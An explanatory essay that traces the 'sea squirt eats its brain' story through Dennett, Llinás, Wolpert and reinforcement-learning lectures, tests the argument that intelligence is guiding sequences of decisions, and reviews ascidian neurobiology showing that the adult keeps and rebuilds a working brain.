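# The sea squirt that digests its brain, and the idea that intelligence exists to guide sequences of decisions

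## The sea squirt argument and who has used it

Sea squirts, or ascidians, are marine animals that feed by filtering seawater. They belong to the tunicates, which are among the closest living relatives of the vertebrates, and biologists know the genus *Ciona* best. A sea squirt begins life as a swimming, tadpole-shaped larva and spends its adult life sessile (fixed to one spot). During metamorphosis, when the larval body is rebuilt into the adult one, the animal loses most of its larval nervous system. Since at least the early 1990s, philosophers, neuroscientists and teachers of artificial intelligence have drawn a lesson from this life cycle about what brains are for, and some have extended it to what intelligence is.

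The argument starts from a popular story that biologists would correct in several places, above all its ending, since the adult sea squirt has a brain of its own. In the story, a young sea squirt with a simple brain and a simple eye swims about looking for a home. It attaches itself to a rock and never leaves. Since it no longer needs its brain, it eats it, and it spends the rest of its life filtering water without one.

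### Philosophers and neuroscientists

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told the story in *Consciousness Explained* (1991, p. 177). He argues that an organism that moves about in search of better surroundings must keep deciding what to do next, and needs a nervous system to control its activities in space and time. His example is the young sea squirt. Once it has found its rock, it no longer needs its brain and eats it. Dennett compares this to getting tenure at a university, a comparison he tentatively credits to the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás.

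Llinás published his own version a decade later in *I of the Vortex* (2001), where he argues that thinking is internalised movement. He starts from plants, which do well without nervous systems, and infers that only multicellular creatures capable of organised, active movement need one. The sea squirt is his main evidence. Its larva swims for a day or less and has a brainlike ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells) of about 300 cells, an organ of balance and a patch of light-sensitive skin. Once it has buried its head in a suitable surface, it digests "most of its own brain", along with its tail and tail muscles. Llinás concludes that nervous systems evolved only in actively moving creatures.

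Llinás is more careful than many who came after him. He writes that the sea squirt digests "most" of its brain, and he allows the adult a nervous system for running its filter, though he denies that this is a "true" one. But if an animal that never changes place keeps any kind of nervous system, then nervous systems are not exclusive to active movers. His conclusion therefore depends on the word "true", and he gives no test for it. A few lines later he also says that brains are a prerequisite for guided movement in primitive animals. This is a different claim, because moving animals could need brains even if other animals need them too. The loss of the larval brain bears on whether only moving animals need them.

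Llinás argues that moving without a plan is dangerous, which is why anyone who tries to walk down an empty hallway with closed eyes soon wants to open them. The nervous system supplies the plan by making short-lived predictions and checking them against sensory input from moment to moment. In his next chapter, Llinás calls prediction the ultimate function of the brain, so his argument already extends beyond the control of muscles.

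Daniel Wolpert, a neuroscientist and engineer who studies how the brain controls the body, brought the story to a much larger audience with his TED talk *The real reason for brains* (2011), which has had more than two million views. He says we have a brain for "one reason and one reason only", to produce adaptable and complex movements. Most of his argument does not depend on the sea squirt. He argues that movement is the only way to affect the world, apart from sweating, because speech, gesture and writing all go through muscles. Perception and memory can therefore bring an evolutionary advantage only if they drive or suppress some later movement. He then mentions that trees and grass have no brains, and offers the sea squirt as "clinching evidence". He says the first thing the animal does on the rock is digest its brain and nervous system for food, and he repeats the tenure joke without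 crediting anyone.

In Wolpert's later version of the story, the sea squirt digests all of its brain, not most of it as in Llinás's, and Llinás's thesis about which animals have nervous systems becomes a thesis about the sole purpose of brains. This stronger wording is not standard in the field. In the textbook chapter *Sensorimotor integration*, Merlo writes only that moving around and interacting with the environment is one of the main advantages of having a brain.

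According to a chapter in Stein, Bennett and colleagues' *The curated reference collection in neuroscience and biobehavioral psychology* (2016), many tunicates break down their nervous systems after settling because a brain uses too much energy to be worth keeping, a reason that other versions mostly leave implicit. The chapter's conclusion is broader than Wolpert's: the main reason for having a brain is to control movement and also to plan and carry out suitable actions, using memories of which past actions succeeded. The first name on the collection, J. Stein, is probably the John Stein whom Wolpert lists in his *Curriculum Vitae* as one of his two supervisors at Oxford from 1989 to 1992, so the two versions may well have a common origin. Dennett also got the joke from someone else, Llinás. The number of authors who tell the story is therefore a poor guide to how many looked into it independently.

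### The story in courses on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Emma Brunskill, who teaches it at Stanford, put the sea squirt near the start of her course. Brunskill (2018), in *CS234*, describes the subject as learning to make good sequences of decisions, then turns to the animal on a slide headed "RL, Behavior & Intelligence". In childhood it has a primitive brain and eye, swims around and attaches to a rock. In adulthood it digests its brain and sits. This suggests, she writes, that the brain helps to guide decisions, and she adds in brackets, "no more decisions, no need for brain?" She credits the example to Yael Niv, a neuroscientist who studies reinforcement learning in humans and animals. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 1*, uses the same slide.

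Brunskill uses the same facts as Wolpert, but her lesson is about decisions rather than movement, because she reads the end of swimming as the end of deciding. She is also more tentative than he is, as her question mark shows. The heading and the neighbouring slides place intelligence alongside the ability to make good sequences of decisions. A student can easily conclude that the two are the same, though she doesn't state this on these slides.

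The text of her 2026 slides no longer mentions the sea squirt, but it still links decision-making with intelligence. In *Lecture 1*, Brunskill (2026) calls learning to make good decisions under uncertainty an essential part of intelligence. She also quotes the hypothesis in "Reward is enough", a paper by David Silver and colleagues, that the aim of maximising reward can by itself give rise to most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence.

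Other courses took the story from Wolpert. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a University of Toronto course taught in winter 2020, Garg shows the sea squirt under the heading "Decision Making & Motor Control", next to a sentence he attributes to Wolpert: "The brain evolved, not to think or feel, but to control movement." The sentence and the animal also appear in *Introduction to RL* (2023), a Carnegie Mellon University lecture with slides by Katerina Fragkiadaki. The wording matches the summary TED published with Wolpert's talk.

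Fragkiadaki writes in her slides that sea squirts digest their brain "when they decide not to move anymore", which makes settling the animal's last decision. She defines behaviour as a sequence of actions with a particular goal. She also writes that people consider learning behaviours that adapt to a changing environment the hallmark of human intelligence, but concedes that intelligence is hard to define.

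All of these courses use the sea squirt to introduce *learning*, but the popular story describes no learning. The larva in it could follow inherited rules from hatching to settlement. Fragkiadaki contrasts agents that learn with agents that carry out preprogrammed behaviour in a static world, but the larva in the story might be preprogrammed even though its world changes.

### Agents, decisions and policies

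An *agent*, in the minimal sense, is a system that selects actions based on what it observes. A *decision* is the selection of one action when others are available. A woman driving home from work makes a decision when she chooses between the motorway and the back road at the first junction. Her choice of music is also a decision, but it doesn't change the rest of the drive. If she takes the motorway, she can't turn off before the next exit, even if she meets a traffic jam. Her route home is a *sequence of decisions*, in the sense used here, because each choice affects both how the trip is going now and which choices she will have next.

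A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. A driver's policy might be to take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam, and to leave at the next exit if one forms anyway. A good policy sometimes requires a worse step now to reach a better position later. Brunskill gives saving for retirement as an example, and points out that delay also makes learning hard, because when a reward comes, the learner has to work out which of many earlier decisions led to it.

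The definition does not require an agent to learn its policy. Someone can write the policy in advance, or evolution can build it in. Brunskill asks her students why programmers should not just write it in advance, and answers with the example of a video game. A colour picture of 100 by 200 points, with 256 possible values for each of three colours at each point, can take (256^(100×200))^3 different forms. No programmer could list the right move for every picture, so the agent has to generalise from the pictures it has seen. A larva with an organ of balance and a patch of light-sensitive skin has far fewer situations to tell apart, and a short list of inherited rules might serve it well.

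### Three claims under one story

Writers draw different conclusions from the sea squirt. The *movement claim* is that brains exist to control movement, and Llinás and Wolpert argue for versions of it. The *decision claim* is that brains exist to guide choices between actions, whether or not the animal changes place. Brunskill suggests it in a bracketed question, and Dennett in a remark about what to do next. The *sequence claim*, which is about intelligence rather than brains, is that intelligence is the ability to make good sequences of decisions, where earlier choices change later options.

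Movement and decision often go together, but examples from Llinás and Wolpert show that they can be separated. Llinás describes the work of the physiologist Graham Brown, who in 1911 studied animals whose spinal cords received no sensation from the legs. The animals still produced an organised gait. On Brown's view, the spinal cord generates the rhythm, with hardly any choice involved, and sensation adjusts it when a foot meets a slippery patch. Wolpert gives the opposite case with chess, where deciding on a move is a separate problem from picking the piece up and putting it down. In 2011 a computer could beat anyone in his audience at choosing moves, while a five-year-old could beat the best robots at handling the pieces.

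The decision claim also differs from the sequence claim. An animal that faced the same isolated choice repeatedly, with no choice affecting the next, would make decisions but have no sequence to plan. It is unclear from the popular story whether the larva lives this way. In that story, its one major choice is where to settle, and afterward it has no further choices to prepare for.

### The argument in steps

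None of these authors sets out the whole chain from the animal to intelligence. Put together from their several versions, it runs as follows.

1. A sea squirt larva has a brain, which guides its swimming and its choice of a place to settle.
2. After settling, the animal never changes place again.
3. After settling, it digests its brain and lives without one.
4. A brain uses a lot of energy, and natural selection tends to remove an organ that does not repay its cost.
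5. So the larva's brain repaid its cost only by guiding movement.
6. So brains in general exist to control movement (the movement claim).
7. To control movement is to choose between actions, so brains exist to guide decisions (the decision claim).
8. An animal's choices change the choices it has later, so what brains exist to guide is sequences of decisions.
9. Intelligence is the ability that brains evolved to provide, so intelligence is the ability to make good sequences of decisions (the sequence claim).

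Step 3 is a claim about anatomy, and as stated it is false. Even if it were true, the argument would still have to justify the inferences from one animal to all brains, from movement to decision, and from what brains evolved for to what intelligence is.

**From one animal to all brains (step 5 to step 6).** The sea squirt is attractive as evidence because the same individual, with the same genes, has a brain while it swims and supposedly none when it stops, whereas a tree and a dog differ in countless ways. But much else changes at the same time. Llinás notes that the larva's gut and gills are not yet open or working, so the animal begins to feed at about the time it stops travelling. It also loses its tail, including the muscles that the larval nervous system served. At most, the example shows that this animal's larval brain was not worth keeping for its adult life, which is very little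 evidence about why other animals have brains.

Wolpert also uses "movement" in two senses. When he argues that everything we do to the world goes through movement, he means any muscle contraction, including the small ones in speech. When he adds that the settled sea squirt no longer needs to move, he must mean travel from place to place, because the adult still contracts its body and squirts water when it does. Speech and writing support the movement claim only if movement means muscle contraction, but in that sense the adult sea squirt never stops moving, and Wolpert should expect it to have a brain.

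**From movement to decision (step 6 to step 7).** Brown's walking animals are a problem for this inference because a nervous system can produce organised movement without selecting among alternatives at each step. A defender can answer that a rhythm is only useful to an animal that also starts, stops and steers it, and that these are choices. Wolpert's view is compatible with this answer. He writes of suppressing movements as well as driving them, and an animal that holds still while a predator passes has done something useful without moving. In *The man with the golden brain*, a University of Cambridge profile that followed the talk, he says that memory, cognition and sensory processing exist for the sake of action, and he describes plans to study decisions and actions together. But if holding still counts as an action, an animal fixed to a rock can have plenty of decisions to make, so we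 can't infer that it stops deciding when it stops swimming. Brunskill's question, "no more decisions, no need for brain?", rests on the assumption that the adult has no decisions to make.

**From what brains evolved for to what intelligence is (step 9).** Even a correct account of why brains evolved would not define intelligence. Llinás comes closest to a definition when he writes that moving creatures must move "intelligently", and explains that they need at least a rudimentary strategy or some working rules about the world they move through. This makes intelligence a quality that movement can have or lack, but does not rule out its being something more. People also use organs and abilities for purposes that had no part in their origin. Pianists play with fingers that evolved for grasping, and mathematicians may likewise be using abilities that evolved for steering bodies. A defender of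 the sequence claim can reply that a mathematician also chooses one step after another, each opening some lines of proof and closing others. That is a serious reply, but it rests on an analysis of what mathematicians do, for which the sea squirt provides no evidence.

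## What happens to the larva's brain when it settles

Step 3 of the argument is that the settled animal digests its brain and lives without one. Biologists have followed the brain's cells through metamorphosis in *Ciona*. An adult *Ciona* releases 5,000 to 10,000 eggs, and the larva that hatches from an egg is about 1 mm long and has roughly 2,600 cells. The larva never eats, and lives on yolk until it has settled and turned into a juvenile that can filter water.

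### The larva's nervous system

The larva's central nervous system is a tube along its back, as in a vertebrate embryo. The tube widens at the front into the brain vesicle, the part best described as the larval brain. A narrow neck joins the vesicle to the motor ganglion, which contains the neurons that drive the tail muscles, and a thin nerve cord runs from there down the tail. The brain vesicle contains a pigmented cell for sensing gravity, the otolith, and a simple eye, the ocellus. In *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate*, Kourakis, Borba and colleagues (2019) count 30 light-sensitive cells, three lens cells and a cup-shaped pigment cell in the ocellus. The ocellus is part of the brain, not a patch of light-sensitive skin as Llinás described.

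Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen (2016) mapped the wiring of this system in *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis*. They cut a single larva into almost 7,000 slices, none thicker than 100 nanometres, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the neurons from slice to slice. They found 177 neurons and 6,618 synapses, the contacts through which a neuron passes chemical signals to another cell. More than a quarter of the synapses (1,772) were with muscle. Because the map shows only one larva, some of its details may be peculiar to that animal. For example, the mapped larva has an unpaired inhibitory neuron in the motor ganglion, but Kourakis and colleagues report that a second larva, still under study at the time, has complete pairs.

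Other sources give different numbers of neurons, partly because they count different things. The figure of about 330 includes every cell in the central nervous system, even the ependymal cells, which line the tube's central canal and have no axons. Llinás's "about 300 cells" is close to this total, so it probably isn't a count of neurons. Ryan and colleagues imaged 301 of these cells, missing some at the very front and in the tail, and classed 177 as neurons because they had axons and outgoing synapses. The "~170" in later papers, such as the one by Kourakis and colleagues, is the same count in round numbers.

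The lowest neuron counts reflect a disagreement about which cells are neurons. Nydam, Saffo and Di Gregorio (2023), in *Women in tunicate research*, describe an earlier count by Dianne Nicol, who cut larvae into thin sections and counted the nuclei. She found an average of about 335 cells, 65 or 66 of them in the tail. She judged about 68% of the cells to be non-nervous, which leaves about 107 neurons. Terakado, in *Formation of Nervous Systems and Neural Stem Cells in Ascidians*, gives about 100 neurons and 245 ependymal cells. Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues (2026), in *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis*, give fewer than 100 neurons and 250 glial (supporting) cells. These totals are close to the 330 or so cells reported in other sources. The count of 177 neurons is better because it is based on tracing axons and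 synapses, though it comes from only one larva.

### Swimming and choosing a site

The larva doesn't feed, so it has little to do but survive, disperse and settle somewhere with food and the chance to reproduce. Soon after hatching, it swims up towards the surface. It can find its way up by sensing gravity alone, since larvae still swim up after researchers destroy the ocellus. Later it swims down, away from the light, which takes it towards the shaded surfaces where sea squirts settle. From about an hour and a half after hatching, it also starts to swim when the light suddenly dims (the shadow response), beating its tail about 32 times a second. Ryan and colleagues suggest that much of the larva's early behaviour may serve to get it into the current and keep it away from filter feeders that would eat it.

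The two responses to light use different circuits. In the first, 23 light-sensitive cells sit against the pigment cell, which shades them from one side, so their activity depends on where the light comes from. They excite relay neurons, which pass the signal through the motor ganglion to the muscles. In the second, seven unshaded cells respond to dimming. They use GABA, a transmitter that usually inhibits the receiving cell, and connect to relay neurons, most of which probably use GABA too. Kourakis and colleagues argue that the seven cells inhibit these relay neurons, which then inhibit the swimming circuit less. They base this on the wiring and on the behaviour of larvae given a GABA-blocking drug or carrying a mutation that removes the light-sensitive cells.

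Inherited rules could produce all of this, including the switch from swimming up to swimming down. But the larva's responses can also change with experience. Repeated changes in light can sensitise swimming larvae, according to Negrón-Piñeiro, Wu and Di Gregorio (2020), in *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*. Larvae can also habituate, meaning that they respond less to a repeated stimulus, and the change lasts for a short time. The popular story leaves out this limited learning, though it is much simpler than learning where to settle.

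The larva comes closest to making a decision when it chooses where to settle. *Bioadhesion in ascidians* describes how it explores a surface by touching it quickly with its papillae, three small sensory organs at the front of the body that also secrete glue. In *Polymodal sensory perception drives settlement and metamorphosis of Ciona larvae*, Hoyer, Kolar and colleagues (2024) studied what the sensory cells in the larva's skin detect. They exposed larvae to chemicals and to touch, and recorded the response with calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow more brightly when they are active. The same cells responded to both, but their pattern of activity differed between stimuli. Some chemicals made larvae more likely to attach and begin metamorphosis, and others made them less likely. Caetano Avritzer's *Multitasking Sensory Neurons in the Brain of a Marine Invertebrate* reports that several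 sugars encouraged settlement, while terpenes, which some marine animals produce for defence, discouraged it. Earlier work had shown that *Ciona* larvae prefer rough surfaces.

Caetano Avritzer says the papillae have about 30 sensory neurons. The review *Sensory cells in tunicates* reports exactly four papilla neurons in each of the three papillae, or 12 in total. It also mentions other papilla cells that may be sensory, and Avritzer's figure may include some of them. By either count, the larva uses very few cells to sense the chemistry and texture of a surface.

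Whether this is a decision depends on what the brain does with the sensory signal. The University of Bergen's *Decoding Sensory Navigation*, an account of the same experiments, reports that attractive and repellent cues produced very different activity across the whole brain, which suggests that the brain sorts cues into good and bad before the larva stays or leaves. This fits the minimal definition of a decision, because the larva could do either, and what it does depends on what it has sensed. The sensory response alone would not be enough to count as a decision. *Threat-induced behavioral plasticity in two invertebrate chordates integrates sensory and neuromodulatory inputs* reports that the papilla neurons responded strongly to water that had held copepods (small crustaceans), but the water by itself did not trigger the larva's threat response.

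### From attachment to the adult ganglion

*Sensory cells in tunicates* reports that mechanical stimulation of the papillae is both necessary and sufficient to trigger metamorphosis, and that damage to the development or function of the papilla neurons can block it. Work on *Ciona* suggests that these neurons turn contact with a surface into the signal for the tail to retract, according to *Using CRISPR/Cas9 to identify genes required for mechanosensory neuron development and function* (Johnson, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023). The University of Bergen has since reported that two proteins in the papillae, both anoctamins, are required for both settlement and metamorphosis.

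The larva then absorbs its tail. Larvae that Capitanio and colleagues raised at 18°C had attached and absorbed at least half of the tail by 10 to 11 hours after hatching. By 14 to 18 hours, the body had started to rotate on its new stalk. Cells in the tail die by apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, which begins at the tip and spreads along the tail through skin, muscle and the notochord (the stiffening rod that supports it). The nerve cord disappears too, but this removes few neurons directly because the cord consists mostly of ependymal cells and of axons from neurons in the motor ganglion.

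For a long time, it was unclear what happens to the rest of the nervous system. Terakado describes an older view in which the adult's ganglion grows out of a small duct beside the larval brain, with no contribution from the brain itself. In *Ependymal cells of chordate larvae are stem-like cells*, Horie, Shinki and colleagues (2011) marked cells in the larva with fluorescent proteins that change colour under light, then looked for the marked cells after metamorphosis. They found that the animal keeps most parts of its larval central nervous system, except for the nerve cord in the tail, and uses them to form the adult one, although most of the larval neurons disappear. The surviving neurons include some motor neurons, even though the tail muscles have gone, and some that use the transmitter glutamate. Ependymal cells help to build the adult system, and some of them become neurons.

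Horie and colleagues call the ependymal cells "stem-like". Terakado doubts that they are stem cells in the strict sense, which keep dividing and renewing themselves. By his figures, they make up over 70% of the larval central nervous system, a surprisingly large share for stem cells. He suggests that they may instead be precursors that wait until metamorphosis to mature. The disagreement makes little difference to the sea squirt argument, because on both accounts cells already in the larva's nervous system go on to form the adult's brain, the cerebral ganglion.

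Some adult neurons begin developing before the larva settles. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) followed cells in the neck of the larval nervous system. These cells kept dividing while the larva was still swimming, although earlier work had described most of them as dormant. Some had begun to grow axons several hours before the tail retracted. The team gave four neck neurons on each side a protein that ultraviolet light turns from green to red, and exposed the larvae to the light before metamorphosis. Afterwards, they found red cells in the cerebral ganglion. Untreated juveniles had only green ones, so the red cells must have existed in the larva.

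These cells probably become the neurons that control the beating hairs on the adult's gill slits. The hairs move water and food through the body. The marker did not show the axons clearly enough for Gigante and colleagues to be certain. If they are right, the swimming larva is already growing part of the nervous system it will use to feed as an adult.

Gigante and colleagues also changed which cells survived. When they blocked FGF, a signal between cells during development, the neck cells turned into larval neurons and died during metamorphosis, and the juveniles lacked the axons that normally reach the gill slits. When they kept the FGF pathway switched on, the cells stayed immature in the larva but later recovered and grew those axons. So a neck cell's fate depends heavily on signals it receives before the larva attaches.

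A 2026 study by Capitanio and colleagues adds some evidence about how the animal breaks down its larval tissue. They compared proteins from swimming, settled and metamorphosing animals, and 405 of the 1,152 proteins they identified changed in quantity between stages. Those that changed around settlement included many that cells use to break down their own contents. Some are involved in autophagy, in which a cell takes apart and recycles its components, and others belong to the proteasome, which destroys individual proteins. They found few changes in proteins for apoptosis. They think autophagy may matter more than apoptosis late in the transition, but say they could have missed apoptosis because cells often activate the relevant proteins without making more of them.

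This is weak evidence about the brain in particular. Each sample came from 200 whole animals, so a change could come from the skin, the tail or any other part of the body. More than half of the 405 proteins come from genes that are active in at least one type of larval neuron, but many of those genes will be active in other tissues too.

### How accurate is "digests its brain"?

"Digests" is a fair metaphor for autophagy, which means self-eating, and for the absorption of the tail into the body, but the larva can't digest its brain in its gut, which is not yet working. Wolpert goes further by saying that the animal digests its brain for food. An animal that has not yet eaten may well reuse material from its dead cells, but Capitanio and colleagues measured quantities of protein, not where the material ended up. The tail would probably supply far more material than the brain, which is a very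 small part of the larva.

The word "brain" is the bigger problem, because most of the larval neurons disappear but most of the structure around them survives. Llinás's "most of its own brain" is defensible if "brain" means the larval neurons, but not if it means the whole organ. Wolpert's version, in which the animal digests its brain and nervous system, is false either way. More accurately, the sea squirt discards most of its larval neurons and builds an adult brain, partly from the cells that surrounded them.

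### Does the brain go because the decisions have ended?

Brunskill's question could be about an individual larva or about evolution. For the individual, the answer is almost certainly no. If a larva lost its neurons because it had stopped making decisions, the loss would have to result from a period without decisions. But while the larva still has to choose a site, it is already growing adult neurons, and FGF is already influencing which cells will survive. *Optogenetic activation of primary sensory neurons induces metamorphosis in Ciona* describes a system for switching on the papilla neurons with light. As its title states, this is enough to start metamorphosis, even though a flash of light carries no information about whether the animal will have decisions to make afterwards.

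The loss of larval neurons looks like part of a developmental programme that contact with a surface sets off. Chemicals and textures in the larva's surroundings can affect when metamorphosis begins by encouraging or discouraging it. Gigante and colleagues also note that development is more variable after metamorphosis than in the embryo, where cell divisions follow a fixed pattern. But the experiments give no sign that a neuron's survival depends on how useful it is to the animal at the time.

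This programme still needs an evolutionary explanation, and natural selection might have favoured it because adults have fewer decisions to make. The cell biology can't rule that out. However, Horie and colleagues give a more direct reason for the rebuilding, which is that the animal replaces the larval organs its nervous system controlled with new adult ones. Neurons that steer a swimming tail are of little use for running gills and siphons, so the animal would need different neurons even if it had just as many decisions to make.

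## What the settled adult does with its new brain

The adult sea squirt has a working brain, and by most accounts it is larger than the larva's. Mackie and Burighel write in *The nervous system in adult tunicates* (2005) that adults have "perfectly good brains, an order of magnitude larger than those of their larvae". They add that adult behaviour is as well suited to a fixed life as larval behaviour is to a swimming one. The biologist Zen Faulkes used this passage against the popular story in two posts on his blog NeuroDojo, *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008) and *Eating your own brain* (2010), the second published the year before Wolpert gave his talk.

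### How large the adult brain is

A *Ciona* larva has 177 neurons in its central nervous system, so an adult with an order of magnitude more would have roughly 1,800. Tolstenkov, Norland and Chatzigeorgiou (2026), in *Embodied postural dynamics underlie behavioral diversity in a benthic sessile chordate*, repeat the claim and specify that it refers to neuron number, but they give no count. The closest available figure is for a colonial sea squirt, *Botryllus schlosseri*. Thompson, Anselmi and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions from both the brain and the vascular network guide behavior*, put its adult brain at 780 to 900 neurons at its peak.

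That is about five times the count for the *Ciona* larva, but the comparison mixes two species, and *Morphology and evolution of the central nervous system in adult tunicates* reports considerable variation between species. An adult *Botryllus* is also about 2 mm long, while the *Ciona* that Tolstenkov and colleagues filmed was about 11 cm tall. A tenfold difference in *Ciona* is therefore plausible, though these counts don't prove it. Whatever the exact figure, the adult has a brain, which contradicts the popular story that it lives without one.

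The adult also has many neurons outside its brain. In *Innervation of ascidian siphons and their responses to stimulation* (2006), Mackie, Burighel and colleagues studied *Corella inflata*, a solitary sea squirt from the Pacific coast of North America. They estimated that each of its two siphons has about 8,000 sensory neurons, each of which sends an axon to the brain.

### Where the nerves go

Water enters an adult sea squirt through the oral siphon and leaves through the atrial siphon. The cerebral ganglion lies between the two siphons. Osugi, Sasakura and Satake (2017), in *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, traced its nerves in animals whose neurons make a fluorescent protein. Eight main nerves leave the front of the ganglion and ten leave the back. Four of the front nerves branch to the eight lobes around the mouth of the oral siphon. Six of the back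 nerves each supply one of the atrial siphon's six lobes. The other eight nerves go to the body wall.

Osugi and colleagues also found two visceral nerves where earlier researchers had seen one. These run back through the body beside a network of neurons, and together they connect the ganglion with the rectum, the ducts for eggs and sperm, and the ovary. Osugi and colleagues point out that the map shows where nerves go but not what they do. Earlier experiments partly explain their role in the ovary, where the central nervous system releases a peptide that makes developing egg follicles grow.

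This peptide makes eggs grow, which is a problem for Wolpert's view that brains exist for "one reason and one reason only", to control movement. He could reply that brains first evolved to control movement and gained other functions later. But the adult sea squirt can't show whether that is true, because its ancestors had nervous systems long before it existed.

The adult ganglion also has distinct regions. In *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*, Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity at 1,949 spots on 12 thin sections from three adults. Genes for making neurotransmitters and for synapse function were active mainly in the outer layer, the cortex. Many were most active in its central part, and they were less prominent at its front and back ends. Genes for calcium signalling and for the cell's internal skeleton were active in the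 core, or medulla. An atlas of 23 signalling peptides, *Two- and three-dimensional neuropeptidomic landscape in the central nervous system*, divides the ganglion into at least three areas.

Zeng and colleagues measured patches of tissue rather than single cells, and estimated the finer detail with software that sometimes misses weak activity. Even a perfect map would show only which signalling equipment the neurons have, so researchers have to watch the animal to find out what it does with that equipment.

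### How adults respond to touch, particles and chemicals

When Mackie and colleagues lightly touched the oral siphon of *Corella*, the atrial siphon closed and the oral siphon stayed open. Biologists call this the crossed response. The tentacles inside the oral siphon often drew together, narrowing the gaps for incoming particles. Water was flowing normally again within seconds. A stronger touch made both siphons and the nearby body wall contract, squirting water out of both openings. The beating hairs on the gills, which drive the feeding current, also stopped, so a squirt interrupted feeding for longer than a light touch did.

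These responses help the animal keep out large particles. Mackie and colleagues released plastic beads into the water entering the siphon and watched about 100 of each size go in. The animals reacted to 88% of beads 500 to 600 micrometres wide and 61% of those 355 to 425 micrometres wide, but to fewer than 8% of those under 125 micrometres. They almost completely lost the ability to react to the beads when the researchers cut their tentacles short. A single bead from the middle range usually caused a crossed response, while several arriving together caused a squirt. Beads that rolled in slowly and landed gently often caused no response, so the animal may detect the force of impact rather than size itself.

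Tolstenkov and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour. They collected wild *Ciona* adults in Norway, fixed them upright in tanks and filmed them, using software to track 18 points around the outline of each body. In 43 undisturbed animals, they distinguished three states. In the static state the animal hardly moved, in the selective state it contracted partially, and in the dynamic state its siphons and trunk contracted together. The static state lasted longest and the dynamic state shortest. These animals always passed through the selective state between the other two.

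The researchers then poked 28 animals near the oral siphon, directed a flow of water at 23 others, and compared both groups with 52 undisturbed animals. The poked animals tended to contract fully straight away and could then go directly into the static state, which undisturbed animals never did. The flow of water caused no immediate full contraction, but contractions became more likely about five and a half minutes later. The researchers had not expected this result, and it needs to be replicated.

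Animals poked near the oral siphon spent more time contracted with their siphons closed than animals poked at six other places on the body (six to ten animals for each place). The team also released chemicals near the siphon (17 to 19 animals per group). Carvacrol, which repels *Ciona* larvae, caused the most prolonged changes in posture. Butanol attracts larvae but caused strong contractions in adults, so adults may not share the larva's preferences.

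Tolstenkov and colleagues found that they could approximate the animals' postures by combining five basic shapes in different proportions. They write that this reconstructs almost all the postures, which is somewhat generous, because the five shapes account for over 87% of the variation in an already simplified description of the outline. The postures of worms, flies and zebrafish can be described about as compactly, so the small number of shapes doesn't mean that the adult has little to do. Another analysis sorted the postures into 16 recurring types, and the time animals spent in each type depended on the stimulus.

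The researchers conclude that the adult brain can select which of these types of behaviour to use and for how long. Their videos show that the animal responds differently to different stimuli, but they can't show how much of this depends on the brain. The siphons have some local pathways that still work after the ganglion is removed. The researchers also delivered the stimuli by hand, so some of the differences between animals may reflect how hard or how long they poked each one.

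### A brain that lasts a week

*Botryllus* provides a different test, because its adults grow and lose a brain while staying in one place. A larva settles and founds a colony, which grows by budding. Each adult in the colony has its own siphons, heart and brain. In the laboratory colonies that Thompson and colleagues studied, all the adults died together every seven days and a new generation of buds replaced them. The number of neurons in each new brain peaked three or four days after the siphons opened, then fell to zero by the end of the cycle.

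Thompson and colleagues filmed six neighbouring adults for 15 minutes every two or three days over 21 days, and counted how often their oral siphons closed. As the colony replaced its adults, the number of closures followed roughly the same weekly cycle as the number of neurons, peaking when the brains were mature and falling to zero when the adults died. In electrical recordings, mature brains produced complex activity from many neurons, while brains near the end of the cycle produced only occasional signals that appeared to come from a single neuron.

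The timing fits the idea that the brain drives the siphons, but the rest of the animal is dying too, and weakening muscles could also reduce the number of closures. A drug experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Anatomical and functional organisation of the cholinergic nervous system*, Anselmi, Yılmaz and colleagues (2026) injected colonies with curare, which blocks one type of receptor for the transmitter acetylcholine. The siphons stopped opening and closing spontaneously and stayed relaxed, while the heart kept beating. Curare might have acted in the brain, at the junctions between nerve and muscle, or at both, but in each case the result suggests that ordinary siphon movements depend on signals from nerves.

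Only the founder of a *Botryllus* colony was ever a larva. Every later member develops from a bud, never swims and never chooses a site, yet grows a brain of up to 900 neurons. These brains are harder to reconcile with the popular story than the adult brain of *Ciona*, which someone might dismiss as a leftover from the swimming stage. The colony also spends energy growing new ones every week. If a brain justified its energy use only in an animal that travels, natural selection would have favored losing this one. Selection might have been unable to remove it if the same developmental process also builds organs the animal needs, but a defender of the story would have to show that.

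### Life without the ganglion

Researchers can also test what the adult brain does by removing it. Dahlberg, Auger and colleagues (2009), in *Refining the Ciona intestinalis Model of Central Nervous System Regeneration*, cut out the ganglion and the gland beside it. After this operation, *Ciona* looks normal and continues to filter water and feed, but it reacts differently to touch. When a siphon was touched, intact animals retracted the whole body in about 80% of responses and closed both siphons in about 20%. A day after the operation, the animals were much less responsive and closed only the touched siphon.

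Mackie and colleagues found much the same in *Corella*. Without a brain, it lost the crossed response and the squirt, and its siphons closed only slowly and weakly. But the hairs on its gills still beat steadily, it caught food in mucus and passed it through the gut, and its heart kept working. When the researchers cut the brain in half between the parts serving the two siphons, each siphon could still close as quickly and strongly as before, but the two no longer acted together. So at least in *Corella*, the brain makes the responses fast and strong and coordinates them across the body, but basic feeding doesn't require it.

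*Ciona* can also grow a new ganglion, as Schultze discovered in 1899. Dahlberg and colleagues followed this process in 30 animals, examining them every other day. The outer coat healed in about four days. By about day 8, neighbouring cut nerves had merged and the wound in the pharynx had closed. Nerves from the front and back joined after about two weeks, and a thin new ganglion was present by about day 17.

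Behaviour returned in a similar order. Around day 13, animals about 6 cm long began to close both siphons together when the atrial siphon was touched, and animals about 11 cm long began to do so around day 19. Retraction of the whole body returned later, as the ganglion formed, and in some animals the crossed response returned later still. Bollner and colleagues had earlier found that several transmitters reappear in their normal pattern, although the new ganglion stays smaller than the old one.

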